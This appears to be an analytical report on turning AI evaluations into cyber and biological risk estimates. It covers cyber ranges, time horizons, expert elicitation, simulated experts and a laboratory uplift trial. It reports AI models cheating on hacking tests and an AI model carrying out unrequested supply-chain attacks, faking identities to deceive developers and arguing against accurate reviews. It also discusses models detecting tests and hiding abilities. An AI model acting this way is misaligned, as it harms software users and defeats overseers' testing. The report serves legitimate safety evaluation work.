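The Last Ones is still much easier than most real targets. It has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for the attack. AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. Mathur's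 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models started with no passwords and had to obtain the password, stored in scrambled form, that controls the research part of the network. They tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built their own tools. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was watching for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's chance of getting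 in, or of staying hidden from a competent security team.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The advice is reasonable despite these reservations, because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time under the same conditions.

### When the score reaches the top

Some testers try to avoid a fixed maximum score by measuring a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. AISI uses a reliability of 80% for hacking tasks, and METR, a research non-profit, is best known for a 50% horizon on software tasks. In theory the measure can rise indefinitely, but testers can estimate it well only if they have tasks long enough that the system fails them.

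AISI ran out of such tasks in May 2026. The longest in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that an AI system reads and writes. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

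Estimates become unstable when a system completes nearly all the test tasks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If it completes 18 out of 20 ten-hour tasks, its odds at ten hours are 9 to 1, so they fall to even at 90 hours, which is its 50% horizon. If it completes 19, the odds are 19 to 1 and the horizon is 190 hours. If it completes all 20, the calculation gives no finite answer. A single extra success can therefore more than double the estimate, and both finite estimates are far beyond the longest task tested.

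Testers therefore have to decide how to score runs in which the system cheated, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried this at least sometimes in its hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimated horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. None of these values is a sound input for a risk model on its own. Analysts could use the lowest as a cautious estimate of what the system can do by permitted means. For misuse, a successful cheat may count as evidence of ability if it would also work on a real target, because criminals do not care whether their AI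 system follows the rules of a test.

The trend in horizons helps in judging how soon an estimate will become obsolete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Horizons would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

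### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what an AI system can do when someone directs it to try, while behaviour tests measure how often it does something harmful that nobody requested. Behaviour matters most in risk models where the AI system itself starts the harmful sequence. In these cases there is no criminal group to count, and how often the sequence begins depends partly on the system's behaviour.

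In September 2026 AISI reported a test of this second question, in a simulation that could not touch live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people will use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI specified which local parts of the simulation it could touch and ruled out everything else.

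These percentages depend on both willingness and skill, since a system has to attempt an attack and succeed at it. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack *activity* in GPT-6 Astra than in the two older models, so skill alone probably does not explain the increase. A risk model would do better to use attempts and completions as separate indicators, because some safeguards make attempts rarer and others make them fail.

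The rates also depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI's own test of whether its models stay within an authorised target ranked them in the opposite order to AISI's simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI's system card, which reports its safety tests, also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, but both sets of findings could be accurate. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval. A system that behaves this way might pass any test in which it receives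 a clear refusal.

For the same reason, analysts cannot estimate the number of attacks by multiplying 29.2% by the number of times people use GPT-6 Astra. They also need records of use to estimate how often real runs resemble AISI's simulation. If people run the model a million times a year and one run in 10,000 resembles the simulation, there would be 100 such runs and about 29 attacks. If only one run in a million resembles it, the expected number of attacks is about 0.3.

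AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a system might behave better if it suspects it is being watched or take more liberties if it believes nothing is real. Some evidence suggests that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. AISI's publication list includes a report on AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests, and a later entry on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in AISI's incident.

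### Abilities that a test misses

Under-elicitation means that a test result falls below what the system can do, often because the token limit is too low. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon tests to keep results comparable across years. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Simple tools around the model also limit its performance. AISI's capped results are therefore useful for measuring a trend, but they are a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

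Safeguards can also lower a test score. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results, gives GPT-6 Astra 41% on a hacking test called CyberBench, while the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B gets 68%. GPT-6 Astra's low score seems inconsistent with its perfect record on Zero Energy. The table doesn't explain the gap, but it lists times of about four minutes for GPT-6 Astra and more than 41 for Qwen, which is consistent with GPT-6 Astra refusing many tasks or giving up early. A risk model that pairs a risk indicator with a control indicator needs the score without safeguards. Otherwise, analysts subtract the effect of the safeguards twice, once in the test score and again in the control indicator.

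Finally, a system may hold back because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It may recognise this even without obvious clues. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

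Bayes' rule shows how much this possibility weakens a reassuring result. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. The test comes back negative. The probability that the system has the ability is then

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 2.7%

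Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable system does not show the ability, whether by design or because the testers failed to draw it out, and that the test is then always negative. The chance of a negative result from a capable system rises from 10% to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%. The calculation becomes

0.20 × 0.37 / (0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 9.3%

The same negative result leaves more than three times as much risk. Repeating the test hardly helps if a system that hides the ability once will hide it every time. After three negative results, the probability that the system has the ability is still about 9%, whereas analysts who ignored hiding and treated the results as independent would put it at 0.03%. A different kind of test would be more useful, such as one with a far larger budget or one on a version of the system that developers have trained not to refuse.

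The 30% figure is invented, and it is the hardest number in the calculation to measure. Testers can measure false alarms on systems known to lack an ability, but they cannot count the systems that successfully hid an ability. Analysts can at least state the figure they assume and show how much the estimate changes when they vary it.

### Replacing a saturated indicator

When a benchmark reaches its ceiling, a developer can switch to a harder one, but a 20% score on the new test does not mean that the danger has fallen since the old test showed 95%. The two series need a common scale. CAISI builds one with a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and both are numbers on the same scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving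 a task by ten. In its simplest form the rule is:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Suppose all the tasks in an old test have a difficulty of 1,000. A system that solves 91% of them has odds of success of 10 to 1, which gives it an ability of 1,400. If it solves 64% of a new test, its odds there are about 1.8 to 1. Odds 5.6 times lower correspond to 300 more points of difficulty, so the new tasks have a difficulty of 1,300. A later system with an ability of 1,800 would score 99% on the old test and 95% on the new one.

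The developer can now also convert its thresholds to the new test. If the old rule required stronger safeguards at a score of 60%, that score corresponds to an ability of about 1,070, and a system with that ability would solve 21% of the new test. The stronger safeguards therefore have to apply from 21%. A developer that kept the 60% threshold would relax its own rule without deciding to. The conversion does not show that the original threshold was right, and experts still have to estimate what success on the new tasks would mean for each step of an attack.

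Linking two tests requires AI systems that solve some but not all of the tasks in both. Developers should therefore introduce the new test before AI systems solve every task in the old one, and include some easier tasks in it. Zero Energy's success rates provide almost no link, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did, which shows a jump between the two systems but not its size. Costs still differ after success rates reach 100%. Help Net Security reports a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per solution for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost per success could extend the series for a while, and it is also relevant to how many attacks a criminal group can afford.

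A common scale assumes that one number can describe a system's ability, and Irregular's results by difficulty level cast doubt on that. Estimates from little data are also imprecise. For example, CAISI's figure for Kimi K3 has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks.

Contamination can distort the link too. If a system saw the old tasks in training, its score on them overstates its ability. The new tasks then look harder than they are, and later systems that solve them look stronger than they are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes one remedy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the tasks before, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.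 Both versions use the same type of task, which makes them easier to compare. But the new version is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot use it to check OpenAI's figures or compare other companies' systems.

FrontierCyber could replace Cybench for scenarios that involve breaking into software. It uses real products with no planted flaws, and its top level remains unsolved. However, other researchers have not yet used it as widely as Cybench, and its difficulty levels would need revision before anyone could rank systems by the hardest task they solve. Murray and colleagues' criteria would probably exclude it today, even though it distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which a saturated Cybench would not do.

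## Expert estimates that turn test scores into risk

A test score places an AI system on a scale of ability, but a risk model needs probabilities and quantities, so modellers use expert elicitation to get from one to the other. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI do this within a six-step method:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step succeeds.
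3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI system that performed at a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers into a range of estimates for the yearly damage.

The score becomes a probability in step 5, so the results depend heavily on how well experts can answer that question.

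### Asking about a hypothetical AI system

The researchers first rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use the fastest human team's time on each task. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so a language model ranks its tasks in four ways. The model scores each task, estimates how long a human would take, repeatedly picks the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picks the hardest. The researchers merge the four lists with a points system and check the result against a specialist's ranking of some tasks. They then select about five tasks from across the difficulty range, avoiding tasks that require the same skills.

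For each selected task, experts estimate the chance that attackers would complete a given step if they had full access to an AI system and that task were the hardest it could solve. "Can solve" means that the system succeeds in more than nine attempts out of ten on that task and on all easier ones. The researchers encourage experts to consider what else such a system could probably do, because attackers do not need to solve the task itself.

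The discussion follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. The experts then compare their reasoning in a meeting led by experienced forecasters, and each gives a second set of estimates. They do not have to agree, because the researchers combine the estimates mathematically.

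Making these estimates for a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. One of the cyber models has ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert has to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. To reduce this work, the researchers skip any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI.

The researchers next fit a curve to each answer. For probabilities they use the beta distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

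(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's curve for the number of criminal groups runs from 5 to 45 and peaks at 10. Its mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6 = 15, which is 50% above the most likely value because the curve extends much further upwards than downwards. The expected damage depends on the mean, so an expert's range can affect the result as much as the best guess does. In each run, the researchers' Monte Carlo simulation draws all its values from the curves of one randomly chosen expert.

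### A first trial with Cybench

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried a shorter version of this procedure on a single step. In their scenario, a criminal group sends tailored phishing emails to a large company, installs malware and then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. Experts estimated only the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware, assuming the phishing had worked. The researchers gave them a baseline of 25% without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study.

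The researchers invited twenty experts, and nine took part in the two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after the first hour, so there were seven people's answers for the two easiest tasks and five for the other three. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. The table gives the average of each group's final answers, calculated from the researchers' published individual estimates.

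| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Fastest human team | Chance of success, group A | Chance of success, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the result as a 30–35% chance of success with the AI systems of the time and 40–65% with a system that could solve all of Cybench. Such systems now exist, so the higher range is the relevant one.

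The two groups disagreed about how much an AI system that can solve the puzzles would help criminals. Group A reasoned that it would help a great deal, because many criminal groups have limited technical skill. Group B argued that real malware development is messy and requires solving many connected problems at once, while the puzzles are isolated problems. Its members also thought that few criminals know how to use an AI system well. For the hardest task, group A's estimate is 2.9 times the baseline and group B's is 1.5 times. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage would nearly triple under group A's estimate and rise by half under group B's.

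Five answers from two groups also contain less information than five independent ones, because the members of each group discussed the tasks. The two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers for each of the three hardest tasks, and group A's final answers for the hardest task ranged only from 70% to 75%. Discussion corrected at least one outlier, when an expert lowered a first estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, but it can just as easily spread a mistaken argument through a group.

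The procedure may have pushed the estimates up, because the experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty and some felt they ought to raise their estimate each time. Group A's average still fell slightly at the third task, which one member considered more tedious than creative, even though the fastest human team had taken three times as long on it as on the second. Experts also asked how well defended the company was and how much time the criminals had, neither of which the scenario specified.

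The researchers concluded that more hacking puzzles would not settle the disagreement. They want tests that more closely resemble the steps of an attack, such as trials that measure how much AI helps people. Their reasoning is persuasive because both groups had the same scores and still reached different conclusions.

### Nine cyberattack models

Murray and colleagues later applied the full method to nine types of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware at a small company. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. For the other eight types, they used simulated experts, meaning a language model that answers as if it were a cybersecurity specialist.

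The table shows how the estimates change when attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. The attacker levels come from a published scale that runs from amateurs (1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (5). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so the table shows only the direction of each change.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected damage | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
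|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Rises most | Rises |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Rises | Does not rise |
| Theft and sale of login details | 2 | Rises | Rises |
| Flooding a target's systems with traffic | 3 | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware at a small company | 3 | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware at a large company | 3 | Falls | Rises |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rises | Rises |
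| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rises | Rises |
| Espionage | 5 | Falls | Does not rise |

The estimates rise well above the October 2025 level for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. For sabotage of large sites, the simulated experts reasoned that AI in 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but a system that solved both benchmarks probably could.

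Phishing rises most because, according to the simulated experts, AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. But the risk model has no test of persuasion, so these estimates are tied to hacking scores. The large increase therefore probably comes more from the language model's general knowledge about AI than from anything the benchmarks measured.

The simulated experts explained the two falls by arguing that AI tools would hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, in that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. In the PERT example, a range of 5 to 45 around a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 15. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean drops by a third, to 10.

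Events also cast doubt on the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites an investigation Anthropic published in November 2025, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A capable group would be unlikely to hand over so much of its work to a tool that mostly hindered it, though the finding does not prove that AI made the campaign more successful.

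Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its causes, to find out what drives the increases. Because the factors multiply, the calculation reduces to comparing logarithms. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success and increases the number of attackers by half, so expected damage triples. The logarithm of 2 is 63% of the logarithm of 3, so the higher chance of success accounts for 63% of the increase and the extra attackers for 37%.

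No single factor dominates across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure. AI makes the most difference to getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and causing the final damage, but this varies by model. The increase also doesn't consistently follow the attackers' skill.

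The researchers used two pairs of models to test whether AI would enable attacks on larger victims. For ransomware they found no clear sign of this, since the number of attackers targeting small companies grew but the number targeting large ones hardly changed. For sabotage, the number of groups attacking large sites grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks grew more slowly on large sites. Comparisons within one set of models are more trustworthy than the absolute figures because some errors affect both sides equally. But simulated experts supplied most of the estimates, so the comparisons also depend on how reliable those simulated experts are.

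### Language models as simulated experts

The simulated experts are all Claude Sonnet 4.5, given five different professional profiles. One example in the methods paper is the leader of a team that stages mock attacks on large companies. The system is prompted to work out what the benchmark task requires, infer what else an AI system with that ability could do, and then give an estimate with a range. Simulating the experts makes it possible to produce the thousands of estimates that nine risk models require. One human specialist reviewed all the resulting values for implausible ones.

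The SaferAI team ran four checks before relying on this approach, and Murray and colleagues summarise them. The simulated experts could partly predict from a description how long a Cybench task would take humans. They generally expected more help from AI systems that solved harder tasks. Their estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. They also closely matched one of two groups of human experts, in both their estimates and their reasons.

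The last check provides only weak support, because the human groups in the Cybench pilot disagreed so widely that an estimator can match one of them and still be wrong. Which group it matches also affects the result. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts tend to agree with the more conservative humans, so the estimates for eight of the nine models may be systematically too low.

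Both humans and simulated experts estimated the ransomware model for small companies, so their answers can be compared directly. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their answers were often lower, by as much as 70%. If all three quantities in the risk equation were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The actual gap in the estimated increase was smaller but still exceeded a factor of ten in places.

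The simulated experts also sometimes made the logical error of expecting less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could solve all the easier ones too. They disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because the five expert profiles used the same language model and so their opinions were not independent.

The human answers are also an imperfect standard. One expert estimated a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their views were further from the group's. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison cannot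 show whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to them.

### Why consistent estimates can still be wrong

As a further check, the researchers took AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and asked the simulated experts to estimate the uplift from each score separately. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts are internally consistent.

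Checking for consistency is useful because an estimator that gives very different answers to equivalent questions must be wrong at least once. But the check can't detect errors that shift both answers by a similar amount. If the true chance of success is 70% and the simulated experts underestimate how useful AI is to criminals, they might answer 38% for one benchmark and 40% for the other. Those answers would pass the check, even though both are about 30 percentage points too low. Small differences can also compound. If ten factors are multiplied together and each is 5.73% higher with one benchmark than with the other, their product is 75% higher.

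A check on the human review has the same limit. The researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read critically and could spot planted errors, but he could not have spotted an error he believed himself. The experiment also involved only one person.

*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes five tests for models of this kind: whether the structure matches known attacks, whether specialists find it plausible, whether it leaves out anything important, whether its results agree with other measures of risk, and whether it predicts new incidents. Only the prediction test compares the model with events, and SaferAI's checks do not include one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope to register predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking.

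Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the simulated answers, and its own Cybench score of 55% set the level for "the best AI of October 2025", so in effect it was estimating how dangerous attackers would be with a system like itself. If it does not recognise one of its own abilities, it may fail to use that ability in a test and also leave it out of the estimate, and both errors would make the risk look smaller. A system that deliberately hid its abilities could also lower both the test score and the risk estimate, although there is no sign that this happened here.

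The circularity goes beyond the estimates, because a language model ranked the BountyBench tasks, and in the Cybench pilot Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write the task descriptions that the human experts read. Language models also learn from published expert opinion, so they agree with experts partly because they are repeating them. Using language models from several developers would reduce errors specific to one system, but not errors that come from shared training material.

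Simulated experts can still show which factors most influence a result, so that human experts can spend their limited time on those factors. But a low estimate from a simulated expert is poor evidence that a system is safe.

### What happens when factors move together

The ransomware model for small companies has ten factors, which form 45 pairs. The errors in any pair could be correlated. For example, if experts underestimate how much AI helps criminals get into a network, they probably also underestimate how much it helps criminals move around inside it.

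A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose every factor has a typical error that multiplies or divides it by 1.35, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the total is the sum of ten logarithms. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

10 × 0.3² + 2 × 45 × ρ × 0.3²

The first term comes from the ten separate factors and the second from the 45 pairs. For the results below, we assume that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and set the middle estimate of yearly damage at $100 million.

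| Correlation between each pair | Average damage | Damage level with a 5% chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $157 million | $476 million |
| 0.1 | $235 million | $859 million |
| 0.3 | $529 million | $2.0 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect in the answers of nine experts, nearly doubles the high-end figure. For a developer with a tolerance of $200 million a year, the average would be within tolerance if the errors were independent but above it if they were slightly correlated. The calculation exaggerates the effect for steps that already succeed most of the time, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage have no such upper bound.

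SaferAI's models are somewhere between full independence and full correlation. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and all the estimates depend on the same two benchmark scores. Each run uses one expert's answers, which captures disagreement between experts but not the possibility that one expert's errors all go in the same direction.

The methods paper describes two ways to add such links. Modellers can insert a common cause, such as the attackers' skill, that affects several steps. If they cannot identify one, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that makes variables rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. Murray and colleagues used neither method for correlated errors, to keep the models simple. Until someone can estimate the correlations, modellers could at least run the simulation with several assumed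 values and report how much the result changes.

The simplified structure has another drawback. Murray and colleagues explain that their network can calculate the overall chance of success but not how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. An investigator who learned that AI had helped attackers get into a computer network could not use this finding to update the estimates for later steps.

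### Other ways from evidence to risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes a network that would allow such updates. Modellers would start from a written threshold, such as a rapid change in attackers' methods that outpaces defence, and break it down into measurable variables. In the phishing example, the node for the increase in AI-enabled phishing has four possible states, whose probabilities could depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools. A final node could give the probabilities that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

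Measurements could replace expert guesses at some of these nodes. The paper cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised phishing messages. Messages written by human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing messages had a click rate of 12%. In an earlier modelling study by Lohn and Jackson, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. A click rate measures the relevant step of a phishing attack much more directly than a score on hacking puzzles does. But the nodes are illustrative, and a working version would still need expert estimates wherever data are missing.

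Another approach estimates costs instead of probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose typical attack sequences. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the cost of these steps. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $50,000 to write code that exploits a flaw and $5,000 to gather information about the victim. Using AI to halve the cost of the code would save $25,000, while using it to gather the information for free would save only $5,000.

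Costs are often easier to measure than probabilities, and testers already record what an AI system spends on each successful attack in a simulation. But experts would still have to judge how much harm a saving leads to, because that depends on how attackers respond. Attackers whose costs fall by 25% could carry out a third more attacks on the same budget. They might instead keep the money, or be limited more by the police or a shortage of suitable victims than by cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more types of risk and do not require a common unit for time, money and knowledge. They regard the two approaches as complementary, and cost estimates could improve their own figures for the number of attempts.

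Modellers can also use less precise estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), as Murray and colleagues summarise it, places likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. It multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. The 38% and 72% from the Cybench pilot might well fall in the same band. This avoids a false impression of accuracy, but a system that doubled the risk could stay in the same band and trigger no response.

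For biological risk, Righetti (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI starts from the result of a hypothetical trial and asks how much more likely that result would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In the example that Murray and colleagues give, AI increases the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. This kind of conditional estimate separates AI's effect on people's abilities from how people use those abilities. Halstead and Righetti have applied similar reasoning to AI-enabled computer worms.

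The same ten-point rise can imply very different increases in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the share of these students who could synthesise the pathogen from 2% to 12%. The number of capable people then grows sixfold. If the share rises from 20% to 30% instead, the number grows by only half. The probability of an attack would change in the same proportion if dangerous intentions were unrelated to skill and no other step, such as obtaining materials, held attackers back. Neither condition is certain, so experts have to judge how far to adjust the result.

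They also have to estimate the baseline, but history gives only an upper limit. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years rules out a high rate. But even 30 years without a particular kind of attack would be compatible with a chance of up to about 10% a year. Better evidence is available for the share of people who can carry out a laboratory task, because researchers can give the task to one group with AI and another without it.

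## Controlled trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system, deny it to others and set everyone the same task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. If 10% of the people without AI complete the task and 15% of those with AI do, the AI system has multiplied the chance of success by 1.5. Modellers can apply that ratio to the step of a risk model that corresponds to the task. Murray and colleagues list uplift studies among the indicators that a risk model can use.

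A benchmark shows what an AI system can do by itself. The result of a trial also depends on whether people ask useful questions and can act on the answers.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial at a laboratory bench, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

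Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the stock list included materials they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

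Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time.

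Completion rates don't measure partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis was post hoc (not planned before the trial), so it deserves less confidence than a planned one with the same interval.

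For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, this interval implies that between 4.6% and 15.5% would succeed with it.

### How far a null result should move an estimate

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The core tasks proved much harder than expected, and nine successes in total are too few to reveal a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size with such a low baseline would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

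The interval shows how much the result should change a risk estimate. Suppose analysts believed before the trial that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, with a 95% range from no effect to a fourfold increase. Ratios are easier to combine as logarithms. On that scale, the prior has a standard error of about 0.35. The core result has one of

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.24) / 3.92 = 0.61

Bayes' rule weights each source by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives the prior about three times the weight of the trial. The new estimate is therefore

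exp(0.75 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 0.79) ≈ 1.6

The table shows the same calculation for the pooled estimate and for a hypothetical trial with the same success rates and ten times as many people.

| Evidence added to the prior | Ratio in the trial (95% interval) | New estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 (1.0–4.0) |
| Core tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| All five tasks, pooled | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 1.7 (1.0–2.6) |
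| Core tasks, 1,530 people | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) |

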